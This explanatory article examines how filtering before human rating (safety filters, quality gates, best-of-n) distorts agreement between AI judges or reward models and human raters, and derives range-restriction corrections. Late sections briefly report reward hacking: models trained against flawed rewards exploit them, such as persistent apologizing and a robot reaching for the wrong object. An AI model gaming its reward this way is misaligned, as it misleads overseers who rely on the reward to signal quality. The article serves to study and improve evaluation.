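# How prior filtering distorts agreement between AI judges and human raters

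## What judge validation measures and where filters enter

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that scores or compares AI outputs in place of a human rater. It either grades an answer against a rubric, returning a number or a label such as pass or fail, or picks the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then use its score to select outputs or to train another model. People trust judges and reward models because someone has compared their ratings with human ratings of the same outputs, called the validation sample, and reported a figure such as a correlation of 0.8 or agreement on 90% of cases.

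The reported agreement figure describes the sample it came from. That sample often contains only outputs that passed a filter, meaning any step between generation and human rating that lets only some outputs through. The filter may be a quality gate, a safety check or a best-of-n choice, in which a system generates n outputs for one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. The judge's target population, the outputs it will have to grade, may include everything the filter stopped, and agreement there can be far lower or far higher than the reported figure. Psychologists who validate entrance examinations call this problem range restriction and worked out much of its mathematics long ago.

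### From outputs to a reported figure

Human ratings serve as the reference because a judge exists to reproduce them at lower cost. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, describe expert rating as the de facto gold standard for clinical text and judges as a response to its expense. But experts disagree with each other, so their ratings are an imperfect standard. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users rate language models, therefore treats agreement among its three human raters as the practical ceiling for its judge. It also compares the judge's average scores with the humans' on randomly drawn outputs. Agreement among human raters can be low. In one medical benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, a panel of judge models reached an intraclass correlation (defined below) of 0.47 with clinicians,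 which looks poor on its own but is slightly higher than the 0.43 that clinicians reached with one another.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence that most validation studies follow. Researchers collect several human ratings for each output, combine them into a single "gold" label, and compute an agreement statistic between that label and the judge's. *SciIntBench* (2026), for example, tests whether language models keep to research-integrity norms when a prompt pushes them not to. To validate its judges, researchers drew 1,000 model responses, 200 from each of five prompt framings. Three annotators independently labelled every response using the judges' rubric. The researchers then compared each judge with the majority label, overall and for each framing.

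Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both between humans and between the judge and humans. Each of the five framings supplied the same number of responses, so the overall figure weights them equally. A judge used mainly on covert prompts would agree with humans less than that figure suggests. The choice of outputs therefore affected measured agreement even without any filtering.

### The statistics

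Researchers report the comparison in several ways, and the choice matters. Suppose that humans rate five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and that the judge rates each output exactly one point higher, at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Statistic | How to compute it (x = judge's score, y = human rating) | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] | 1.00 |
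| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ, also a rank correlation | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which judge and human pick the same output as better | 100% |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC), agreement form | Variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + residual variance) | 0.83 |
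| Agreement rate | Share of outputs to which judge and human give the same label | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₒ the agreement rate and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance | −0.19 |

The same ten numbers yield a perfect score on one metric and a score worse than chance on another. Correlations and pairwise accuracy measure order and ignore a constant offset. (Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.) The agreement rate and kappa count exact matches. The ICC falls between the two groups because it penalizes the offset relative to how much the outputs vary. Such offsets are common. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge gave GPT outputs an average of 3.85 where humans gave 3.52, and Claude outputs 3.56 where humans gave 3.40. A correlation computed within either family would not reflect the gap.

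Some researchers therefore use more than one statistic. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of many judge models, first computes the Pearson correlation, then computes kappa and compares it with the average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators. The judge in the table would pass the correlation test but fail the kappa test.

Kappa's correction for chance depends on the mix of labels in the sample, which a filter changes. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is the product of the two raters' frequencies for each label, summed over all labels. If both raters pass half of the outputs and fail half, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Two studies with nearly equal agreement rates show how much the mix can matter. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports 90.0% agreement, with a kappa of 0.786, between the judge and the author, who scored responses without seeing the judge's scores. The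 least consistent pair of annotators in SciIntBench agreed on 90.5% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply chance agreement of about 53% in the first sample and about 36% in the second, so most of the difference in kappa comes from the mix of labels.

Agreement statistics can differ widely even within a single study, so an agreement figure is of little use unless the statistic is named. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of trained raters graded business documents, and 61 documents received two complete ratings. The human raters had an ICC of 0.56 but a weighted kappa (a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.21. Weighted kappa between the language model and the humans was −0.40 for one set of raters and −0.21 for the other. The model's scores were also consistently higher than the humans'.

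Of the 49 studies in the healthcare review, 13 reported Cohen's kappa, 11 a Pearson or Spearman correlation, five Kendall's τ and four the ICC. Li and colleagues also give ranges of agreement by type of task, such as 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges pool different statistics, so given the table above, it would be unwise to read much into the gap between them.

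Li and colleagues count 13 studies (26.5%) with no human evaluators. That count is probably too high, because it combines studies that used no raters with studies that did not report how many they used. They name 12 of the 13, and their study-by-study table lists zero raters for five of these and no number for the other seven. Among the 36 studies with human evaluators, the median number of evaluators was three. The reviewers' form for charting each study has fields for the experts, their credentials and the agreement metric, but none for whether the outputs had been filtered before the experts saw them. The omission is understandable, since few validation studies would have reported this.

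### A cloud of points, cut

Range restriction is easiest to see in a scatter plot of outputs, with the judge's score on the horizontal axis and the human rating on the vertical. If the judge is good, the points form a long, upward-sloping cloud, because outputs with higher scores tend to get higher ratings. Restricting the range to the right-hand fifth of the plot leaves only the outputs with the highest judge scores.

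The remaining points follow a line with the same slope as before, and they lie as far above and below it as before. But they cover a much narrower horizontal range, so the line rises less across the cloud, and the vertical scatter is now large relative to that rise. The cloud changes from a tilted ellipse to something closer to a round blob. Correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings follows the line, so it falls even though the judge is the same and makes the same errors.

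X is the judge's score, Y is the human rating, and Z is the score a filter uses when it does not use X. The correlation between X and Y is ρ before filtering and r after. The restriction ratio u is a score's standard deviation after filtering divided by its standard deviation before. If a filter keeps only the top fifth of a normal distribution, u is a little under one half.

McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) consider an extreme case in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, a study of British medical schools. If every admitted student had the top grade, A, in all three school-leaving examinations, the grades would have no spread and could not correlate with anything that happened later. It would still be absurd to conclude that an applicant with three Es would have done equally well.

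A narrow range of scores weakens correlation even without filtering. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with 16 human experts on several qualities of business advice. The rank correlation for how actionable the advice was did not reach statistical significance. Both the judge and the experts had given nearly everything close to the maximum score, so there was little difference to rank. The sample contained almost no advice that nobody could act on, so it could not test how well the judge spots such advice.

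The opposite distortion, range widening, raises a correlation. It occurs when the sample has more spread than the target population, usually because somebody deliberately picked extreme cases.

The theory began in biology, where Karl Pearson studied how natural selection, by favouring certain values of one organ, changes the correlations among others. Glaisher (1902), in *Referee's report by James Whitbread Lee Glaisher*, thought that the questions did not need so much mathematics and that the paper did not suit the *Philosophical Transactions*, which nevertheless published it in 1903. D. N. Lawley returned to Pearson's formulas in 1943. Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004), in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, recount that Pearson's and Lawley's equations already showed how to correct a correlation after selection, whether selection acts on the score under study or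 on another. Robert Thorndike's 1949 book on personnel selection gave testers the versions they still use. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, list admission tests whose validators apply these formulas, including the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination. As recently as 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reported previously unnoticed flaws in how earlier meta-analyses had applied such corrections.

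The psychologist Cyril Burt stated the mistake most plainly, also in 1943. McManus and colleagues quote his complaint about a "time-honoured fallacy": people judged an examination's worth for selecting candidates by how well it ranked the candidates it had already let in. The complaint had little effect. Thirty years later Sir George Smart told a conference of Britain's General Medical Council that school examinations predicted poorly, citing their low correlation with performance among students whom medical schools had admitted largely on those examinations. It is the same fallacy to assess an AI judge's worth for selecting outputs by how well it ranks the outputs it has already let through.

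### What the filter selects on

AI pipelines contain many filters, but their builders seldom think of them as part of a validation study. Li and colleagues describe a "hidden judge problem" in which safety filters that block outputs, scorers that choose which retrieved documents a model sees, and routers that choose which model receives a query all evaluate content, yet none of the 49 studies identified or audited such components. A filter's effect on an agreement figure depends less on its purpose than on the quantity it selects on, which may be the judge's own score, another score, the human labels, or the clarity of the case.

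Selection on the judge's own score, which psychologists call direct selection, matches the picture above. Guerdan and colleagues describe a typical setting, in which a judge estimates how likely an output is to be toxic, say, and the system suppresses the output if the estimate reaches a threshold. Their own experiments avoid the problem because they use items with human ratings on both sides of the threshold. A company that drew its validation sample from the answers its users had received would have the problem, because every output in the sample would have scored below the threshold. Best-of-n has the same effect when the model being validated is the reward model that chose the outputs.

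Selection is indirect when one model selects the answers and a different model is validated. The selection then acts on a score Z that correlates with X, Y or both, as when a safety filter runs before a quality judge. In one system in the healthcare review, a safety-filtering agent works alongside an evaluating agent, and the reported correlations with physicians range from 0.57 to 0.71. Interpreting those correlations would require knowing whether the physicians rated answers from before or after the safety filter.

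Z need not be an ordinary score. In When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution, the judge scored 480 responses from several models under several conditions, but the human check covered only one condition and one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was also the judge. The author says this check does not guarantee validity elsewhere. If that model's responses were more uniform or better than the rest, the 90% agreement comes from a restricted sample, even though no software rejected any responses.

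Indirect selection can narrow a range and also make unrelated measures correlate. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants with uncorrelated test scores and school grades, and admitted the top fifth on the sum of the two. Among those admitted, test scores and grades correlated at −0.71, because anyone with a poor test score needed excellent grades to get in, and the reverse. Each measure then masked the other's value as a predictor, and the test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. A quality gate that adds a judge's score to a reward model's score would work the same way.

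A wide spread of judge scores in the validation sample therefore does not rule out distortion from filtering. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* makes this point about examinations: when a strong result on one measure can make up for a weak one on another, selection can alter a correlation even if the selected group still covers the full range of test scores.

Filters can also be applied in series. Mendoza and colleagues describe applicants for American airport screener jobs, who first had to meet minimum qualifications in an online application. They then took a computerized test, which 48% passed, and those who passed went on to an interview with physical and medical checks, which 86% passed. About two in five of those who took the test passed both it and the final stage. Similarly, an AI output may have to pass a format check, a safety filter and a quality gate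 before any human sees it, and the share that passes each stage may not be recorded.

Selection on human labels can happen before or during a study. A team that validates its judge only on answers that editors had approved has excluded answers with low human ratings (Y), which lowers the correlation much as a cut on X does. Removing unreliable ratings during a study is a milder form of selection. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well models anticipate what a user needs, compared its judge with crowd workers and preregistered a quality check on them. Excluding the one worker who failed the check raised weighted kappa from 0.48 on 275 ratings to 0.50 on the remaining 258, and the paper reports both figures. That increase is harmless. Without a rule fixed in advance, however, researchers may be tempted to classify workers as careless because they disagree with the judge, and the agreement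 figure then partly measures that decision.

The last kind of filter removes unclear cases. Researchers sometimes drop items on which annotators disagreed, reasoning that an item without a settled answer cannot test a judge. SciIntBench kept such items. All three annotators agreed on 88.3% of its 1,000 responses, so keeping only unanimous items would have discarded 117, most heavily among responses to covert prompts. Judges also did worst on those prompts, so their agreement with humans would very likely have gone up.

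Guerdan and colleagues give a reason to keep such items. Many are unclear because more than one rating is reasonable, and judges differ in how they choose when they must pick a single label. On a toxicity task, the judge that ranked first against single-label human ratings was 30% less consistent with human decisions than another judge once the comparison allowed for several acceptable labels. The 30% figure depends partly on the researchers' assumptions, because they had to model which labels humans would have accepted. A sample without disputed items would be unlikely to reveal such a difference.

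Dropping unclear cases also tends to empty the middle of the scale, which leaves the remaining scores more spread out. For *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, human annotators rescored 50 responses that a judge had marked from 0 to 10, and the Pearson correlation was 0.92. The judge and the humans agreed very well on poor and good responses, but the judge was stricter on middling ones. Removing the middling responses would probably raise the correlation further without making the judge any better at the cases people find hard.

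## Decide which outputs the agreement figure must describe

A low agreement figure on filtered outputs can be correct. Suppose a company has a judge score every draft answer and shows users only the top fifth. Across all drafts, the judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.8. Among the drafts that pass, the correlation is about 0.53, by a formula that the next section derives. The 0.8 describes how well the judge separates good drafts from bad ones when it filters. If the company also uses the scores to decide which approved answer to feature, 0.53 is the right figure for that decision, because the low-scoring drafts have already been removed.

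Burt's fallacy was to evaluate the gate by the lower figure. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A vendor might quote the higher figure, 0.8, for a tool that will only sort approved answers, which makes the judge look better than it is.

### A decision procedure

1. Name the decision that the score will settle, such as blocking an answer, choosing between two answers or comparing two models. "Measuring quality" is too vague to identify a population.
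2. List the outputs that will be present when the judge makes that decision. If an earlier filter will stay in place, leave out whatever it removes. If the judge will replace the filter or run before it, include everything.
3. Compare the list with the validation sample. A judge that will grade raw outputs needs a figure from unfiltered outputs, and a judge that will only rank survivors needs one from survivors.
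4. Check whether the judge will choose among answers to the same prompt. If so, measure agreement within prompts, for reasons given below.
5. Ask whether using the score will change the outputs themselves. Training a model on the score does this, so a figure measured before training may not hold afterwards.

A judge used for two jobs needs a separate agreement figure for each. A team that plans to loosen a filter without removing it needs a figure for the outputs that the looser filter will admit, because neither the raw outputs nor those that pass the current filter represent them.

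### Signs of a forgotten filter

Step 3 assumes a team knows which filters its outputs passed through, but often nobody has recorded them. The most dependable sign is the pass rate, which is the number of outputs in the pool that the raters' sample came from, divided by the number the system generated. If the logs show 50,000 generated answers and the pool holds 9,000, something removed the other 41,000. A pass rate of exactly one in four, with one answer per prompt in the pool, suggests best-of-4.

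The scores may also show signs of filtering. If a ten-point scale has no scores below 6 and many just above it, someone probably removed outputs that scored below 6. A filter that used a different score leaves fewer low scores than expected, but no sharp cutoff.

The team can also run the judge on a random batch of raw outputs, which requires no human ratings, and compare the spread of its scores there with the spread in the validation sample. If the standard deviation is 2.0 in the raw batch and 0.9 in the validation sample, the restriction ratio u is 0.45, about what keeping only the top fifth would produce. A ratio near 1 does not rule out distortion from filtering, because selecting on a sum of scores or removing unclear cases may not narrow the range.

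Scores that pile up at the top of the scale are a weaker sign of filtering, because a lenient judge also gives most outputs high scores, as the judge of business advice did in the previous section. Best-of-n selection produces the same pattern. If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean, and these highest scores have a standard deviation 0.70 times the original. For the highest of ten, the figures are 1.54 and 0.59. Scores for the raw batch will distinguish the two cases, because a lenient judge gives high scores there too.

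### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, the judge or reward model has to tell apart n answers to the same prompt. A sample of winners cannot test this, since it holds only one answer per prompt. A sample that pools answers across many prompts can also mislead, even without filtering, because agreement then partly reflects how well the judge tells apart answers to different prompts, which the task does not require.

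Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a judge's agreement with reference scores drops when answers are compared only with others to the same prompt. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and four answers per prompt from versions of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The global correlation, taken over all answers, was 0.47. The within-prompt correlation, taken after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, was 0.27.

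The study also measured what the judge's choices were worth, as a share of the possible gain:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best candidate − quality of random pick)

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best candidate for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about a quarter for a random pick.

Most of the variation in scores lay between prompts. Differences between prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, leaving 26% and 19% for differences among answers to the same prompt. The global correlation combines agreement at the two levels:

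r(global) = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

Substituting the measured values gives 0.53 × 0.77 + 0.27 × 0.22 ≈ 0.47. About 0.41 of this comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, and only about 0.06 comes from agreement about which answers to the same prompt are better. Best-of-n uses only the second kind of agreement.

Removing the variance between prompts acts like range restriction. It shrinks the standard deviation of the judge's scores to √0.26, or 0.51, of its original size, about as much as keeping only the top 30% of a normal distribution would. The prompt corresponds to Z, the variable behind indirect selection, in the extreme case where Z does not vary. Suppose that quality has a variance of 8 between prompts and 2 among answers to the same prompt, and that the judge adds random error with a variance of 6 to every score. The correlation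 between score and quality is √(10/16) = 0.79 over all answers, but √(2/8) = 0.50 for answers to one prompt. It falls because quality varies less among answers to one prompt while the judge's error variance stays the same.

Range restriction is only part of the problem in Landesberg's data, because the judge was also less sensitive to quality differences within a prompt than between prompts. For each one-point difference in reference quality between two answers to the same prompt, the judge's score differed by 0.18 points on average. The published figures imply a slope of about 0.29 for differences between prompt averages. A correction for range alone would miss this lower sensitivity within prompts.

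Ties made matters worse. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in 16%. For 99% of prompts, at least two candidates tied for the judge's highest score. If the judge ties four candidates with true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the system picks one at random, and the quality of its pick is 0.74 on average.

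Landesberg found a similar gap with other judges, on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, which is expected if scores and quality are normally distributed with no ties. An answer whose score is s standard deviations above the prompt's mean score then has an expected quality r(within) × s standard deviations above the prompt's mean quality. On average, the highest score is as many standard deviations above its mean as the highest quality is, so the expected gain is r(within) times the largest possible gain. This rule of thumb is more useful than the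 paper's table of thresholds. The table lists a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, but the judge in the main study had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21.0%.

Rescaling the judge's scores does not help. Landesberg fitted order-preserving corrections that raised global correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. An order-preserving correction can change which candidate scores highest only by creating or breaking ties.

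Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can recover some of the lost information. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison cut the judge's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These percentages are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs were easy controls that set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates both recovery figures. The improvement is still large. When the judge's separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge almost always picked one answer in direct comparison, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% on small quality gaps to 94.1% on large ones, so overall accuracy depends on how many large gaps the sample contains.

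Direct comparison sometimes did worse than separate scoring. In a stricter best-of-4 test on 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain when it compared every pair of candidates and 26.2% when it scored them separately. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores, though on only 40 prompts. Before switching methods, a team should test the new one with the number of candidates it plans to use.

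The unhelpful controls also show how widening the range can hide all of this. When Landesberg added them to the main sample, global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious candidates. If a system does produce answers that bad, the sample should include them at the rate the system produces them.

The gap between the two correlations depends on the task. On 512 mathematics prompts with right-or-wrong answers, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between prompts, and the correlations were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Landesberg considers global agreement often appropriate for comparing whole models by their average scores, because errors on individual answers partly cancel over many prompts. They do not cancel this way when the task is to choose among answers to one prompt.

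### Errors among the highest scores

As n grows, best-of-n relies more and more on the top of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this in terms of the percentile q of an answer's score among all possible answers to its prompt. The winner's percentile has density n × q^(n−1). With four candidates, half of all winners come from above the 84th percentile. With 64, half come from above roughly the 99th. If Q(q) is the average true quality of answers at percentile q, then the expected quality of the winner is

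V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(q) · n · q^(n−1) dq

A reward model can therefore order most answers well and still fail at large n if quality falls among the answers it scores highest. An error confined to the top 1% has little effect until n approaches 100. In one of the researchers' simulations, a reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet its picks eventually got worse as n grew.

Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. One of these models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when choosing between two candidates, and its picks were correct 5.9 percentage points less often when it chose among 32. For three others, picking an answer at random was better than selecting by score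 from any number of candidates.

The researchers then tested whether errors at the top of the scale could predict, on fresh data, where a limit on n would help. These errors predicted it with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. Checking the top of the scale shows the n at which problems begin, but this experiment gives little reason to think that ordinary accuracy misses many bad reward models.

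Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, found a much larger difference in agreement between good and weak answers. They had a language model write rubrics (lists of criteria), scored answers against them, and checked how often the higher-scoring answer was the one GPT-4.1 preferred. GPT-4.1's preferences stood in for human ones. Agreement was 66% to 70% on pairs from a weak model and only 40% to 49% on pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as errors, so a figure below 50% does not mean the rubrics did worse than a coin toss.

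Two answers from a strong model probably also differ less in quality than two from a weak one, so range restriction may explain part of the drop without the rubrics themselves being worse. Either way, the lower figure is the right one for someone who plans to train or select from the strong model. When Zhang and colleagues refined the rubrics using four pairs of excellent answers, agreement on strong-model pairs rose from 40.3% to 49.2%, and a model trained on the new rubrics won 31.4% of health comparisons instead of 21.7%. Agreement on weak-model pairs rose by less than three points, so a test on weak answers alone would have shown little of the improvement.

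### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the difference between that accuracy and the quality of the system that the reward model helps to produce. Three studies directly measured how strongly accuracy is related to system quality, and their results differ partly because they compared different sets of reward models.

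Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used artificial preferences so that the true reward was known. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels reversed. Each reward model in turn served as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimized a language model against each copy and measured how much of the achievable gain the language model kept. The copies' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that share of the gain for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher reward. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

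The choice of test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. The best predictor for PPO was accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked answer and a middling one, while for best-of-n it was accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. The best-of-n result is surprising because that method relies so much on the top of the scale. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-n optimizes less aggressively than PPO, so its results depend less on the very best answers.

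Prompts mattered too. When the researchers used best-of-n on mathematics prompts, the result correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and at 0.29 with accuracy on ordinary chat. Sampling test answers from the same model that would later be optimized did not consistently help. It may be more important for a validation sample to match the target population's prompts and quality range than to come from the same generator.

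The benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers that people voted on in Chatbot Arena. The second has 32 answers from one model to each of 2,555 prompts, marked right or wrong. The researchers filtered the second part, generally dropping prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because the rare correct answers might be lucky guesses and the easy prompts test little. Accuracy on this part therefore describes prompts of middling difficulty, and a team whose users mostly ask easy questions would need a different sample.

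In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training examples for copies of one language model, then collected 12,190 human votes on the trained copies. Of the measures they tested, a reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers predicted the votes best. How well it ranked 20 whole language models had almost no correlation with the votes. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.95, but it chose the preferred answer in only 56.6% of pairs. The copy trained with it scored 1173 with voters, no better than the untrained original at 1178. InternLM2-7B-Reward's ranking correlated less well, at 0.76, but it chose correctly in 62.1% of pairs, and its copy scored 1204.

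A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories also mattered more than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues found the highest correlation with the votes, 0.80, when they used accuracy near the low end of each reward model's category scores. They suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak. This is a reason to report agreement by category, even when the target population is a mixture of categories.

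*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test more like selection. For most of the benchmark, a reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and this best-of-n performance was 0.87. That correlation depends partly on the wide range of quality among the reward models, so someone choosing between two of the leaders should expect the benchmark to be less informative. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and later results among top reward models.

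Choosing the best of several answers is also harder than choosing the better of two. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, counted a reward model as correct only if it ranked a winning answer above every losing one, and scores were on average 17.5% lower than on the two-answer test. Part of the drop occurs because each extra answer is another chance to make a mistake. A two-answer figure will therefore overstate how often a judge finds the best of sixteen.

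In *RewardBench 2*, benchmark scores predicted results less consistently for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained a language model against 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model had one of the top benchmark scores.

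Another reason accuracy may predict training results imperfectly is that it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes are harmless or even helpful in training. For example, a mistake about two answers that the language model would almost never produce is unlikely to do harm.

### When training moves the target population

Best-of-n leaves the underlying language model alone: it draws answers from the same distribution as before and discards most of them. Training against a reward model changes the distribution itself. In the standard formulation, which Zhang and colleagues analyse, the ideal trained model produces an answer with probability

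new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training, and that β is 0.1. Answers with rewards above 0.9 then grow from 10% of outputs to about 63%. A validation sample from the original model would contain few of the answers that the trained model mostly gives.

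Those answers score highly partly for reasons unrelated to quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, such as a stylistic habit that happened to accompany good answers in the preference data. Training favours both. If the habit no longer accompanies good answers when the model is used, training can lower the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

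In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the language model trained against it apologized persistently until training collapsed. If apologies were rare in the original outputs, the flaw would barely have affected an agreement figure computed on them. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, describes a similar weakness in a drawer task. The success detector fired on a larger share of attempts with the wrong object than of real successes, so a robot trained on that signal could learn to reach for the wrong object.

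A team that trains against a reward model therefore needs new human ratings of the trained model's outputs. The standard remedy is to collect them repeatedly during training, though Zhang and colleagues note that this is slow and expensive. Training tends to push rewards into a narrow band near the top, so range restriction alone may lower agreement, even if the outputs have improved. Average human ratings help to show whether this has happened. If they rise along with the reward, a lower correlation may only reflect the narrower range. If they fall while the reward keeps rising, the model is exploiting errors in the reward, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls reward over-optimization.

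## Predict how far a correlation moves after filtering

Once a team knows its target population and has found the filter, it can estimate how far the filter moves a correlation before paying for any new human ratings. One formula covers a filter that acts on the judge's own score X, and a more general one covers a filter that acts on some other score Z. Both start from ρ and predict r. (Running them backwards, from r to ρ, corrects a figure that the team has already measured.)

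A ρ of 0.60 is a realistic starting point. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlated a judge's scores with those of medical experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, though some may already come from filtered outputs.

### When the filter uses the judge's own score

The formula for direct selection assumes that, across all outputs before filtering, average human ratings rise with the judge's score along a straight line, and individual ratings scatter around that line by the same amount at every score.

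When both scores are in units of their standard deviations before filtering, the line has slope ρ. Human ratings then have a variance of 1, of which ρ² comes from the rise of the line and 1 − ρ² from scatter around it.

A filter that uses only X changes how many outputs there are at each judge score. It does not change the ratings of the outputs at that score, so the slope stays at ρ and the scatter stays at 1 − ρ². The standard deviation of X falls from 1 to u, and the variance that comes from the line falls from ρ² to ρ²u². A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of X, divided by the standard deviation of Y, so

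r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Mendoza and colleagues note that both assumptions hold when the two scores are jointly normal before selection. Normality is sufficient but not necessary, as Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, point out. It does help in working out u from a pass rate. For normal scores, the formula gives these values:

| Outputs kept, by judge's score | u | r if ρ = 0.40 | r if ρ = 0.60 | r if ρ = 0.80 |
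|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80% | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Even a lenient filter can cause much of the drop in correlation. Dropping only the worst fifth of outputs lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.50, while tightening the filter from the top fifth to the top tenth lowers it by only 0.04.

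The same result has a form that is easier to remember:

r² / (1 − r²) = u² × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

The left side is the ratio, after filtering, of variance along the line to variance around it. For ρ = 0.60, the ratio before filtering is 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56. Keeping the top fifth multiplies this by 0.22, reducing it to 0.12, so r = 0.33.

Real scores are never exactly normal, but the formula's predictions are reasonably close in two small examples. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses data from people who took both main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The scores correlated at 0.66 overall and at 0.43 among people with more than 1200 on the SAT, where u was 0.51. The formula predicts 0.41. In *Restricted Range*, the correlation between grip strength and another measure was 0.63 for 147 workers and 0.47 for the 73 with the strongest grip. With u = 0.60 from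 the table, the formula predicts 0.44.

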